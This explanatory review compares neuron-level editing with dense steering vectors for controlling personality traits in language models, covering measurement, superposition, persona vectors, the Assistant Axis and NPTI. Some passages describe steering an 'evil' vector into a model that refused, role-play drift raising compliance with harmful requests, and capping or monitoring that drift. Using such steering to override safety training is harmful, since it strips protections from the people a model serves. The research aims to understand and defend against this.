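# Neuron-level personality control in language models, compared with steering along dense directions

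## Traits, neurons and directions in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its text can come across as warm, curt, anxious or orderly. *Personality control* means changing this manner on purpose, usually by describing the wanted personality in the prompt or by training the model further on examples. Newer methods leave the prompt and the trained weights alone and change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. Some of these methods change only individual neurons associated with a trait. Others add one vector, called a *steering vector* or *dense direction*, that shifts the whole activation at once.

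Neuron-level editing and steering along dense directions are algebraically close, because within one layer an edit to a few neurons is itself a steering vector. The two methods differ in which vectors they can produce and in what their success would show about where the model represents a trait.

### Measuring a trait

A *trait* is a stable tendency of behaviour. Most work on models borrows its traits from the Big Five, the standard scheme in personality psychology: openness (curiosity and taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence and self-control), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and trust) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Each is a *construct*, which *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) explains as a property that researchers infer from indicators such as questionnaire answers rather than observe directly.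 The paper uses the Big Five Inventory-2, a questionnaire of sixty short statements that divides each trait into three facets. Extraversion, for instance, covers sociability, assertiveness and energy level. This grouping fits human data well. In both samples of *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, every facet had a loading of at least 0.67 on its own trait, where a loading is roughly the correlation between a facet and its underlying trait.

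The easiest way to measure a model's personality is to give it such a questionnaire. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave each model the 44 statements of an older version and asked it to rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It repeated a question whenever the model didn't answer with a number, and ran the whole procedure 20 times because answers vary between runs.

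Answers collected this way are consistent, but they predict little about how a model behaves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reports that earlier studies found that the answers change with the order of the options, lean towards agreement and socially desirable traits, and fail to reproduce the human five-factor structure. To rule out the human vocabulary as the cause, Contreras wrote 300 new statements about things that models do, such as refusing too readily, and put them to 25 models. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with the ratings that 151 people gave to samples of the models' free text.

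Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the Big Five traits on 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Even when the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the most predictive trait had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07 with behaviour on tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The correlations were low partly because the traits are broad. In people, too, correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20, and a questionnaire about the specific behaviour reached 0.40 on the same three tasks. Still, an intervention that changes a model's questionnaire score may change only its self-description.

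The alternative is to let the model write freely and score the text. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, built a set of situational questions for this purpose, called PersonalityBench. The scorer is usually another language model, the *judge*. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, have GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5, reverse the scale for answers steered toward the low end of the trait, and add the two mean ratings. If H is the mean rating when the model is pushed up and L the mean when it is pushed down, the total is H + (6 − L), or 6 + (H − L). A model that does not respond to steering scores 6, whatever its starting personality, and the maximum is 10. A total above 9 means that the mean ratings of the two steered versions differ by more than 3 points, but it does not show exactly how extraverted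 either version sounds.

Judges do well when two texts differ widely on a trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one text below 20 for "evil" and the other above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs and the other on 29. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found finer scores unreliable and used the judge only to sort texts into three classes. Even then, measured against human labels, the judge's precision (the share of its positive calls that were right) was 0.79 and its recall (the share of true positives that it caught) was 0.82.

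Agreement between two judge models is limited evidence that their ratings are accurate, because both may differ from people in the same way, as *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about its own check. Contreras found one such difference in ratings of verbosity, which correlated with word count at 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for human raters. An intervention that only lengthens answers could therefore score well with the judges. Judged text is still the better measure for steering because it scores the behaviour that the intervention is meant to change. The ratings can distinguish a model steered towards a trait from one steered away from it, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods is weak evidence that one works better.

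### The residual stream and the feed-forward block

These models are *transformers*, which carry a vector of d numbers, the *residual stream*, for every token from the first layer to the last. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream at any depth as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. They also note that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because one could rotate the stream, rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and have the same model. Researchers therefore usually look for meaningful directions in the stream rather than meaningful single coordinates.

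The feed-forward block is where most neuron-level methods work. In current models it has a *gated* form:

h = (σ(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃)W₂

Here x is the block's input, a row of d numbers, and h is the output that the block adds to the stream.

1. The matrix W₁ turns x into a longer row of d′ numbers, z = xW₁, the *pre-activations*.
2. A non-linear function σ acts on each of them separately and gives the *gate outputs*, g = σ(z). The usual choice, SiLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones to near zero.
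3. A second matrix, W₃, turns the same x into another row of d′ numbers, u = xW₃.
4. The block multiplies the two rows coordinate by coordinate (the symbol ⊙), which gives a = g ⊙ u.
5. The matrix W₂ brings a back down to d numbers.

In LLaMA-3-8B, the main test model in several of the neuron studies, d is 4,096 and d′ is 14,336. With 32 layers, that makes about 459,000 neurons.

The last step computes h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … , where wᵢ is row i of W₂, called the *output weight vector* of neuron i. Each neuron contributes its own fixed vector, scaled by its current value. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derived this sum for the older block without a gate and checked which words each vector makes more likely. One vector in GPT-2 makes "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" more likely. In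 an early case of control through individual neurons, they increased the weight of ten such contributions and cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

### Four quantities called "neuron"

Papers on personality neurons define "neuron" in different ways. Deng and colleagues use the gate output gᵢ and count a neuron as active when it is above zero; Wei and colleagues follow them. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the product aᵢ, after gating, as does *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), a study of fear in a model that reads images as well as text. Harada and Hamada use the pre-activation zᵢ. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses neurons outside the feed-forward block, defining each as one coordinate of the output of an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block), before a matrix projects that output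 into the stream.

The differences matter once someone edits the number. The table gives what an added amount δ contributes to the stream at that layer.

| Quantity edited | Change in the residual stream | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation zᵢ | (σ(zᵢ + δ) − σ(zᵢ)) uᵢ wᵢ | Harada and Hamada |
| Gate output gᵢ | δ uᵢ wᵢ | Deng and colleagues; Wei and colleagues |
| Product after gating, aᵢ | δ wᵢ | Zheng and colleagues; Zhou |
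| Coordinate of an attention head's output | δ times the matching row of the head's output matrix | Ernst and colleagues |

Only edits to the product after gating and to the attention coordinate push the stream by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. An edit to the gate output is multiplied by uᵢ, which changes from token to token and can be negative. Raising a neuron's gate output by the same δ can therefore push the stream along wᵢ at one token and against it at the next. For the same reason, a neuron whose gate opens more often in extraverted text does not necessarily push the stream in the same direction each time it opens.

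In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a grammatical task in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were values after gating than when they were coordinates of the block's output h, one matrix multiplication later. They explain this by noting that the non-linearity acts on each inner coordinate separately, which encourages training to align meaningful features with those coordinates. Interpretability researchers call such a set of coordinates a *privileged basis*. The stream does not have one. Strictly, neither does the output of an attention head, because one could rotate its coordinates and undo the rotation in the output matrix without changing what the model computes.

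### From a neuron edit to a steering vector

Here, a neuron's activation is the product after gating. Adding δᵢ to the activation of neuron i adds δᵢwᵢ to the residual stream, where wᵢ is the neuron's output weight vector. Nearly all d entries of wᵢ are normally non-zero, so editing even one neuron adds a dense vector to the stream.

Now take a whole set of edits. Collect *contrastive pairs*, texts alike except that one shows the high end of a trait and the other the low end. Let s be the mean of a over the high texts minus its mean over the low ones, a row of d′ numbers. Adding all of s to the neurons adds sW₂ to the stream. Because W₂ is linear, sW₂ is exactly the difference between the block's mean outputs on the two kinds of text, which makes it an ordinary steering vector for that block. A neuron-level method first chooses a *mask* m, a row with a 1 for every selected neuron and a 0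 for the rest, and adds only m ⊙ s. What reaches the stream is

(m ⊙ s)W₂ instead of sW₂.

Zheng and colleagues' intervention has exactly this form, with a multiplier γ that sets its strength. Ernst and colleagues use the same form for attention coordinates, but give each selected neuron its own multiplier.

A small case shows what the mask does. Suppose a block has three neurons and a stream of two dimensions, with output weight vectors w₁ = (1, 2), w₂ = (3, −1) and w₃ = (−2, 4), and suppose the mean difference is s = (2, −1, 0.5). The unmasked edit adds

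2(1, 2) − 1(3, −1) + 0.5(−2, 4) = (−2, 7).

If the mask keeps only neuron 1, which has the largest difference, the edit adds (2, 4). This vector and the unmasked one are both dense, but they are about 42 degrees apart and their first coordinates have opposite signs, so the mask has changed the vector's direction. If the mask drops only neuron 3, the edit adds (−1, 5), which is within 5 degrees of the unmasked vector. How far a mask turns the vector depends on the sizes of the dropped differences and the directions of those neurons' output weights. Whether the turn helps has to be tested, because the dropped part may be noise or a substantial part of the trait.

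The same example also gives a reason not to read too much into a successful edit. Adding 0.75 to neuron 1 and 1.375 to neuron 3, with neuron 2 unchanged, again adds exactly (−2, 7) to the stream. A real block has several times more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so many different edits produce any given change in the stream, as long as the output weight vectors span it. Later layers receive only the sum. If editing a set of neurons makes a model extraverted, this shows that the resulting vector has that effect, but not that the model itself uses those neurons to produce extraversion.

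The identity holds for one layer at a time. A steering vector computed from the residual stream also includes what the attention blocks and all earlier layers contributed to the difference, so it generally will not equal sW₂. When an intervention touches several layers, the later ones respond non-linearly to the earlier edits. In a translation task, Ernst and colleagues found that some of the neurons with the largest predicted benefit lowered the score of the correct word, and that the best strength for one neuron depended on the strength of another.

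### Superposition

The main reason to doubt that a language model has a single neuron for extraversion is *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues by counting that when features outnumber neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained one to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions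 because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The pentagon also shows *spillover*, the unintended change of one trait through an edit aimed at another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. If one feature lies along the first axis, raising that coordinate by one unit raises the reading of both neighbours by 0.31 and lowers the other two by 0.81, so editing a single neuron does not avoid spillover. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is unclear how much of the toy geometry carries over to real networks. But real networks commonly have neurons that respond to unrelated things, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls superposition perhaps the biggest obstacle to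 interpreting these networks. Superposition also motivates sparse autoencoders, trained networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

Traits are also hard to match to single neurons because they are broad. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes them as aggregates of heterogeneous items. Even a model with a separate neuron for every feature might spread extraversion over many neurons, such as one for small talk, one for exclamation and one for taking charge.

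A small group of neurons could still be enough to control a trait. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons account almost perfectly for how the model handles subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". This result is a reason to try small groups, but it can't be used to estimate how many neurons a trait would take, because agreement is a narrow task that shows in a single token, while a trait shows over whole paragraphs.

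### What "localised" can mean

Claims that a trait is localised in a model run together at least four different findings, each with its own test.

A trait is *readable* at a given place in the model if a *probe* can detect it from the activations there. A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell high from low levels of a trait, or one trait from another. Probes show only association, because, as Zhou points out, a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. A trait can also be readable at layer 20 when all the relevant computation took place at layer 10, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it.

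Some neurons may be *selective units*, meaning that their values differ reliably between the two kinds of text. Researchers find them by scoring every neuron and keeping the highest-scoring ones. This method always returns some neurons, so we learn little from finding a thousand "extraversion neurons" unless we know how selective they are. A selective neuron may also have no effect on the output, if later layers do not use the vector it contributes.

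Steering experiments test whether changing the units is *sufficient* to produce the trait, which is the finding that matters for a method of control. Arora and colleagues use a different test of sufficiency, which they call *faithfulness*. They hold every unit outside the chosen set at its average value and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A set can pass the steering test and fail this one, because a large enough change to its neurons may produce extraverted text even if those neurons contribute little to the model's ordinary extraverted writing.

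Finally, the units may be *necessary*, so that removing them abolishes the trait. Arora and colleagues measure this with *completeness*, the share of the behaviour that remains after they fix the chosen units themselves at their averages; for a perfect set it is zero. The test can understate the units' role if other neurons compensate for their removal, or overstate it if the removal damages the model so generally that every behaviour suffers. To guard against general damage, Zhou requires that weakening the chosen neurons hurt the target emotion more than every matched control does.

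Neurons can be necessary for one behaviour without influencing a related one. Zhou found a sparse set of neurons that the model needed for recognising emotion in photographs, and derived a dense fear direction from the same kind of material. Adding the direction while the model assessed earthquake damage raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, but the neurons contributed nothing to this increase.

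## Steering a trait along one dense direction

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to run a model on two contrasting texts and subtract one set of activations from the other. Researchers don't have to decide which neurons matter, and the computation can take minutes. These vectors can change most traits a great deal, but they are much worse at changing one trait without changing others, even when researchers make the vectors for different traits perpendicular.

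### From one pair of prompts to many

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, ActAdd (short for activation addition), records the residual stream r at one layer for each prompt and takes the difference:

v = r(p₊) − r(p₋)

When the model processes a new prompt, ActAdd replaces r with r + γv at that layer, where γ is the intervention strength. ActAdd does the subtraction separately at each token position, so v contains one vector per position, and it adds each vector only at the matching position in the new prompt.

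In GPT-2-XL, steering with a vector computed from "weddings" and a blank prompt made more than 90% of completions mention weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering had a smaller effect on toxicity. In OPT, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 and made the text less fluent. A vector computed from a single pair of prompts also captures unintended differences between them, since prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment.

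Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over many pairs. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), both texts in a pair contain the same two-option question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. For N questions, with r taken at the answer letter,

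v = (1/N) Σₖ [r(qₖ, yₖ⁺) − r(qₖ, yₖ⁻)]

where qₖ is question k and yₖ⁺ and yₖ⁻ are its two answer letters. The topic of the question cancels within each pair. The difference between the letters "A" and "B" does not, and it disappears from the average only if each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often.

Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors for seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, and added them at every token after the user's prompt. In the larger model, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts being changed) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at γ = 1 and fell to 0.45 at γ = −1. When a system prompt already asked for this behaviour, the vector still raised the probability from 0.79 to 0.93. Steering barely affected sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on these questions, and steering towards it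 lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. In free text, GPT-4's ratings moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues built an automated pipeline that turns a written description of a trait into a steering vector, which they called a *persona vector*. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this pipeline to the Big Five.

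1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half are kept for testing.
3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the answers from 0 to 100. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the same procedure, keeps only answers that score at least 50 both for showing the intended side of the trait and for coherence.
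4. The pipeline averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, then over all answers of each kind, and subtracts: v = mean(trait answers) − mean(opposite answers).
5. The researchers steer with the vector at different layers and keep the layer where it works best.

CAA uses the activations at a single answer letter, whereas a persona vector averages activations over whole responses, which is closer to how a trait appears in text.

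Feng and colleagues computed separate vectors for the high and low end of each Big Five trait. At γ = 2, the judge's score for "outgoing" rose from 45 to 98 and its score for "nervous" rose from 13 to 97. The score for "dependable" stayed at 94. The score for "self-interested" rose only from 8 to 21, and they attribute this small increase to safety training. On PersonalityBench, the vectors averaged 9.60, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning.

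In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and also found that the effect of steering depends on a trait's score without steering. They called a trait *natural* if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and *steerable* if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. They did not compare their vectors with random vectors of the same length, so part of a gain could come from disturbing the model in general.

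A model can have a trait direction even when attempts to extract it from that model fail. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write "evil" answers, there were none to average. Zeng and colleagues therefore computed the vector in a fine-tuned variant that did comply, and added it to the original model. The average evil score reached 62 out of 100 at the best layer, though scores for individual answers varied widely.

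A persona vector can also be used to measure a trait, because projecting an activation onto the vector gives a number that indicates how far the activation points towards the trait. *VSPO* (2026) notes that researchers have used persona vectors both to monitor personality shifts and to intervene on them during or after training. One such intervention, *preventative steering*, adds the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it, and the trait should weaken once the vector is removed.

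In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models with the original extraction code. Trait expression was between 4% and 34% before fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, and between 89% and 100% after it. With preventative steering at the highest strength, sycophancy ended at 28% to 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination at 70% to 95%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed little, varying by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

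The larger side effect was on refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77%. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have weakened the model's refusals, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. Each setting was run only once, but the success rate of harmful requests dropped by a large amount in all three models. A vector built for one trait can therefore also change behaviour that isn't usually considered part of personality.

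### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to induce the high end of each Big Five trait: prompting the model with examples, fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and steering with a mean-difference vector. A classifier judged whether the generated text showed the trait. The table gives the change in the classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives the change in MMLU accuracy, averaged over the five traits.

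| Method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +0.91 | +0.50 | +0.97 | +0.24 | +0.81 | −0.07 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.78 | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.21 | +0.78 | −0.07 |
| Steering | +0.64 | +0.44 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.29 | −0.26 |

Steering came last on every trait and reduced accuracy the most. It also moved a measure of social bias by up to 29.7 points, in a direction that depended on the trait. Openness was hard to increase with any of the three methods, probably because the model already sounded open. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that unsteered models were already near the ceiling for openness, and that prompting did best on a personality questionnaire.

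The size of the MMLU loss suggests that Handa and colleagues steered too hard. Steering towards agreeableness lowered the score by 45 points. Unless the model started above 70%, this left it below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the vector probably disrupted its ability to answer at all. Their main results also include steering for only this one small model. The fine-tuned model had a further advantage because its training examples came from the same dataset as the test.

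Steering works much better when it is better calibrated, as Feng and colleagues' PersonalityBench result shows. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared several interventions on activations in small Llama models, and only adding a vector reliably raised and lowered all five traits. But in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vector when the two conflicted.

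### Choosing where to steer

A vector is quick to compute, but finding the right layer and strength takes much longer. Zeng and colleagues tested five layers at six strengths, which took roughly 10 to 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor. The best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so a setting found for one model does not carry over to another.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, proposed steering at two layers, one fixed in advance for each trait and one chosen for each prompt. They first combined the high-minus-low differences from all layers into one direction per trait, giving more weight to layers that separated the two kinds of text well. To choose the fixed layer, they added a very small amount of this direction at each layer in turn, using neutral prompts, and selected the layer where this changed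 the next-token probabilities most. At run time, the method also selects the layer that is most sensitive for the current prompt. The fixed layer gets a weight of 0.8 and the prompt-specific layer 0.2.

In LLaMA-3-8B, the gap between the high and low versions averaged 2.64 points on a five-point scale with both layers, 1.47 with the fixed layer alone and 0.98 with the prompt-specific layer alone. If the effects had added up in proportion to the weights, the combined gap would have been about 1.4 points. The two interventions apparently reinforce each other within the model, and averaging the single-layer results would not have shown this. Combining the layers helped less in Gemma-3-4B, where the gap was 2.8 points with both, 2.06 with the fixed layer alone and 1.8 with the prompt-specific layer alone.

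To keep the text readable, the steering strength was set to the largest value at which average fluency stayed at or above 3.5 out of 5. Accuracy therefore fell far less than in Gemma-2-2B. LLaMA-3-8B lost at most 2.2 points on MMLU and 6 on ARC-Challenge, a test of scientific reasoning. Ministral-8B lost at most 5.4 points on MMLU and 9 on ARC-Challenge.

### Why perpendicular directions still interfere

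The trait directions in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* overlapped substantially. The cosine was 0.68 between openness and extraversion, and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. This overlap can cause steering one trait to change another, so an obvious remedy is to remove it.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried five ways of doing so in LLaMA-3-8B and Ministral-8B. The strictest uses all five directions at once. If the rows of a matrix D are the directions and G = DDᵀ holds their cosines, the new directions are the rows of

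D′ = G^(−1/2) D

The new directions all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The researchers then steered LLaMA-3-8B up and down along each one and had GPT-4o-mini rate all five traits in the answers. Each cell below is the rating after steering up minus the rating after steering down, rounded to one decimal place.

| Direction steered | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
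|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 1.3 | −2.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Agreeableness | 2.4 | 3.7 | −3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Neuroticism | −1.6 | −3.1 | 3.3 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| Openness | 3.0 | 2.7 | −3.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.1 | 2.6 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The off-diagonal entries, which would be zero with perfect control, averaged 2.18 points in absolute value, about 70% of the average intended change. The openness direction changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Ministral-8B showed similar unintended changes, and steering it along the neuroticism direction hardly changed its neuroticism.

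The mathematics explains why removing the overlap need not help. Let dᵢ be the steering direction for trait i, and let gⱼ be the direction in which a small change to the residual stream most increases the eventual score on trait j. A small push along dᵢ changes that score by about

γ (gⱼ · dᵢ)

To leave trait j unchanged, dᵢ has to be perpendicular to gⱼ, but the correction makes it perpendicular to dⱼ. The two vectors can be very different, because dⱼ measures how activations differ between high and low texts, while gⱼ depends on how later layers respond to a change in activations. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and later layers respond only to the first. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet steering along either has the same effect on the text.

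Many directions have little effect in real models. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. Averaged over ten random vectors, the effect of the addition was at most 0.16 standard deviations for each trait in both models tested. Many different vectors therefore steer a model almost identically, and the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to how similar their effects are.

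The correction was also mild. The new directions retained 83% to 94% of the original signal, so they probably kept much of whatever caused the spillover. A harsher method processes the traits in order and removes from each direction its overlap with the earlier ones, but this damaged the directions. In LLaMA-3-8B, steering "up" along the resulting extraversion direction lowered extraversion by 3.13 points. Some of the spillover may also come from the text or its scoring. A lively, curious answer can read as warm and calm too, and a single judge gave all five ratings.

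Other work gives more reason to think that several traits can be controlled together. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found nearly perpendicular trait directions, which suggests that the angles depend on how researchers compute the vectors. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) computes each new vector while the earlier ones are acting on the model, and reports less interference. Feng and colleagues subtracted the "compassionate" vector from the "outgoing" one, which kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. A second vector can thus offset unwanted spillover if the direction of the spillover is known.

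Combining vectors at full strength is riskier. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in 40. In all 40 failures, both traits were steerable. The combined steering was stronger than steering with either vector alone, so some of these failures may come from excessive strength rather than a conflict between the traits.

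### How few dimensions persona variation needs

Personality may take up fewer dimensions in a model than there are named traits if steering along the five trait directions mostly moves the model along a shared one. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In four models, three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five trait directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks because PCA normally subtracts the average first, which leaves at most four components for five vectors. Three of those would account for 75% of the variation even if the trait directions were perpendicular and equally long.

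In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 characters, from "consultant" to "ghost", and answer 240 questions under five different prompts per character. They discarded answers in which the model did not play the part, then averaged the residual stream for each character. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these averages. A second run with 240 traits instead of characters also gave a low-dimensional space.

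The averages leave out the variation between one answer and the next. In ordinary chat responses, the persona components accounted for only 19% to 34% of all variation in the activations; the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Even a space with few dimensions could involve thousands of neurons, because each component is a dense vector.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lie at one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant lie at the other, close to the model's default persona. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly, as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all characters. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human life or another identity. In Llama and Gemma, strong steering also produced mystical, theatrical prose.

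The axis can also be used for monitoring. Models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Lu and colleagues had a model answer one harmless question in character, then sent it a harmful request. The model complied more often when its first answer was further from the Assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The link is moderate because distance does not separate good characters from bad ones. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant end, but the model complied more often when playing the demon.

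To limit drift, they developed *activation capping*, which changes an activation only when its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ. With v as the axis, scaled to length one, the rule is

r ← r − v · min(r · v − τ, 0)

If the projection onto v is above τ, the minimum is zero and the rule changes nothing. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Unlike a fixed steering vector, capping leaves most ordinary answers almost unchanged.

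These directions seem to exist before assistant training. When Lu and colleagues ran the same texts through the base version of Gemma, which had not had this training, they found nearly identical components. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that vectors taken from early training checkpoints of another model, Apertus-8B, could still steer its finished chat version.

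## NPTI: editing tens of thousands of neurons chosen by firing frequency

NPTI (Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction) starts by identifying which neurons matter for a trait, a step that computing a steering vector doesn't require. Deng and colleagues released it in October 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It was the first large neuron-level method for the Big Five personality traits. NPTI looks for feed-forward neurons that fire more often when a model plays one end of a trait than when it plays the other. While the model writes, NPTI raises the activations of one group of neurons and switches off the opposing group.

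On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, NPTI controls the five traits about as well as a detailed personality prompt. It is less clear what the chosen neurons represent, because the search for them relies on persona prompts throughout.

### PersonalityBench

The search needs a large amount of text in which the model shows one end of a trait or the other, so Deng and colleagues built PersonalityBench to produce it. They used ChatGPT to write short descriptions of people at each end of each trait, such as "an extraverted person who thrives in social settings", and questions about what someone would feel or do in a given situation. Each question combines a behaviour from the IPIP-NEO-300, a public personality questionnaire with 300 statements, with an everyday topic such as travel or technology. For example, one question is whether you would rather join a group fitness class or exercise alone at home. ChatGPT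 then revised the questions to remove wording that hinted at an answer.

This gave 180,000 questions for finding neurons, about 36,000 per trait. The test questions, about 90 per trait, are based on a different source, SocialIQA, an existing dataset about social situations. Five students checked a sample of 400 questions. For every trait, a majority judged at least 90% of the questions able to separate people at opposite ends of the trait, and at least 94% unbiased.

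ChatGPT is also the judge. Its ratings for the two poles combine into a score out of 10, where 6 means the model doesn't respond to steering. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this baseline with an unedited Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 5.99.

### Choosing the neurons

For each trait, the model answers the questions under descriptions of both poles. Over the n tokens generated for one pole, the firing frequency of neuron i, whose gate output is gᵢ, is

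Prᵢ = (number of tokens with gᵢ > 0) / n

and the difference between the poles is

δᵢ = Prᵢ(high) − Prᵢ(low).

Neurons with δ above 0.10 form the high group and those with δ below −0.10 the low group. NPTI ignores all the others.

With so much text, a difference of 0.10 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Suppose a neuron fires on 55% of tokens in extraverted answers and 45% in introverted ones. Someone who saw only whether it fired on one token could correctly guess which kind of answer the token came from 55% of the time. At δ = 0.30, they could guess correctly 65% of the time.

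Zheng and colleagues report an average of 21,223 neurons for the high direction and 22,140 for the low one, which appear to be the sizes of the two groups the threshold selects. Every edit uses both groups, so it changes about 43,000 neurons on average, or 9% of the model's 459,000. The total ranges from about 27,000 for conscientiousness to 60,000 for openness.

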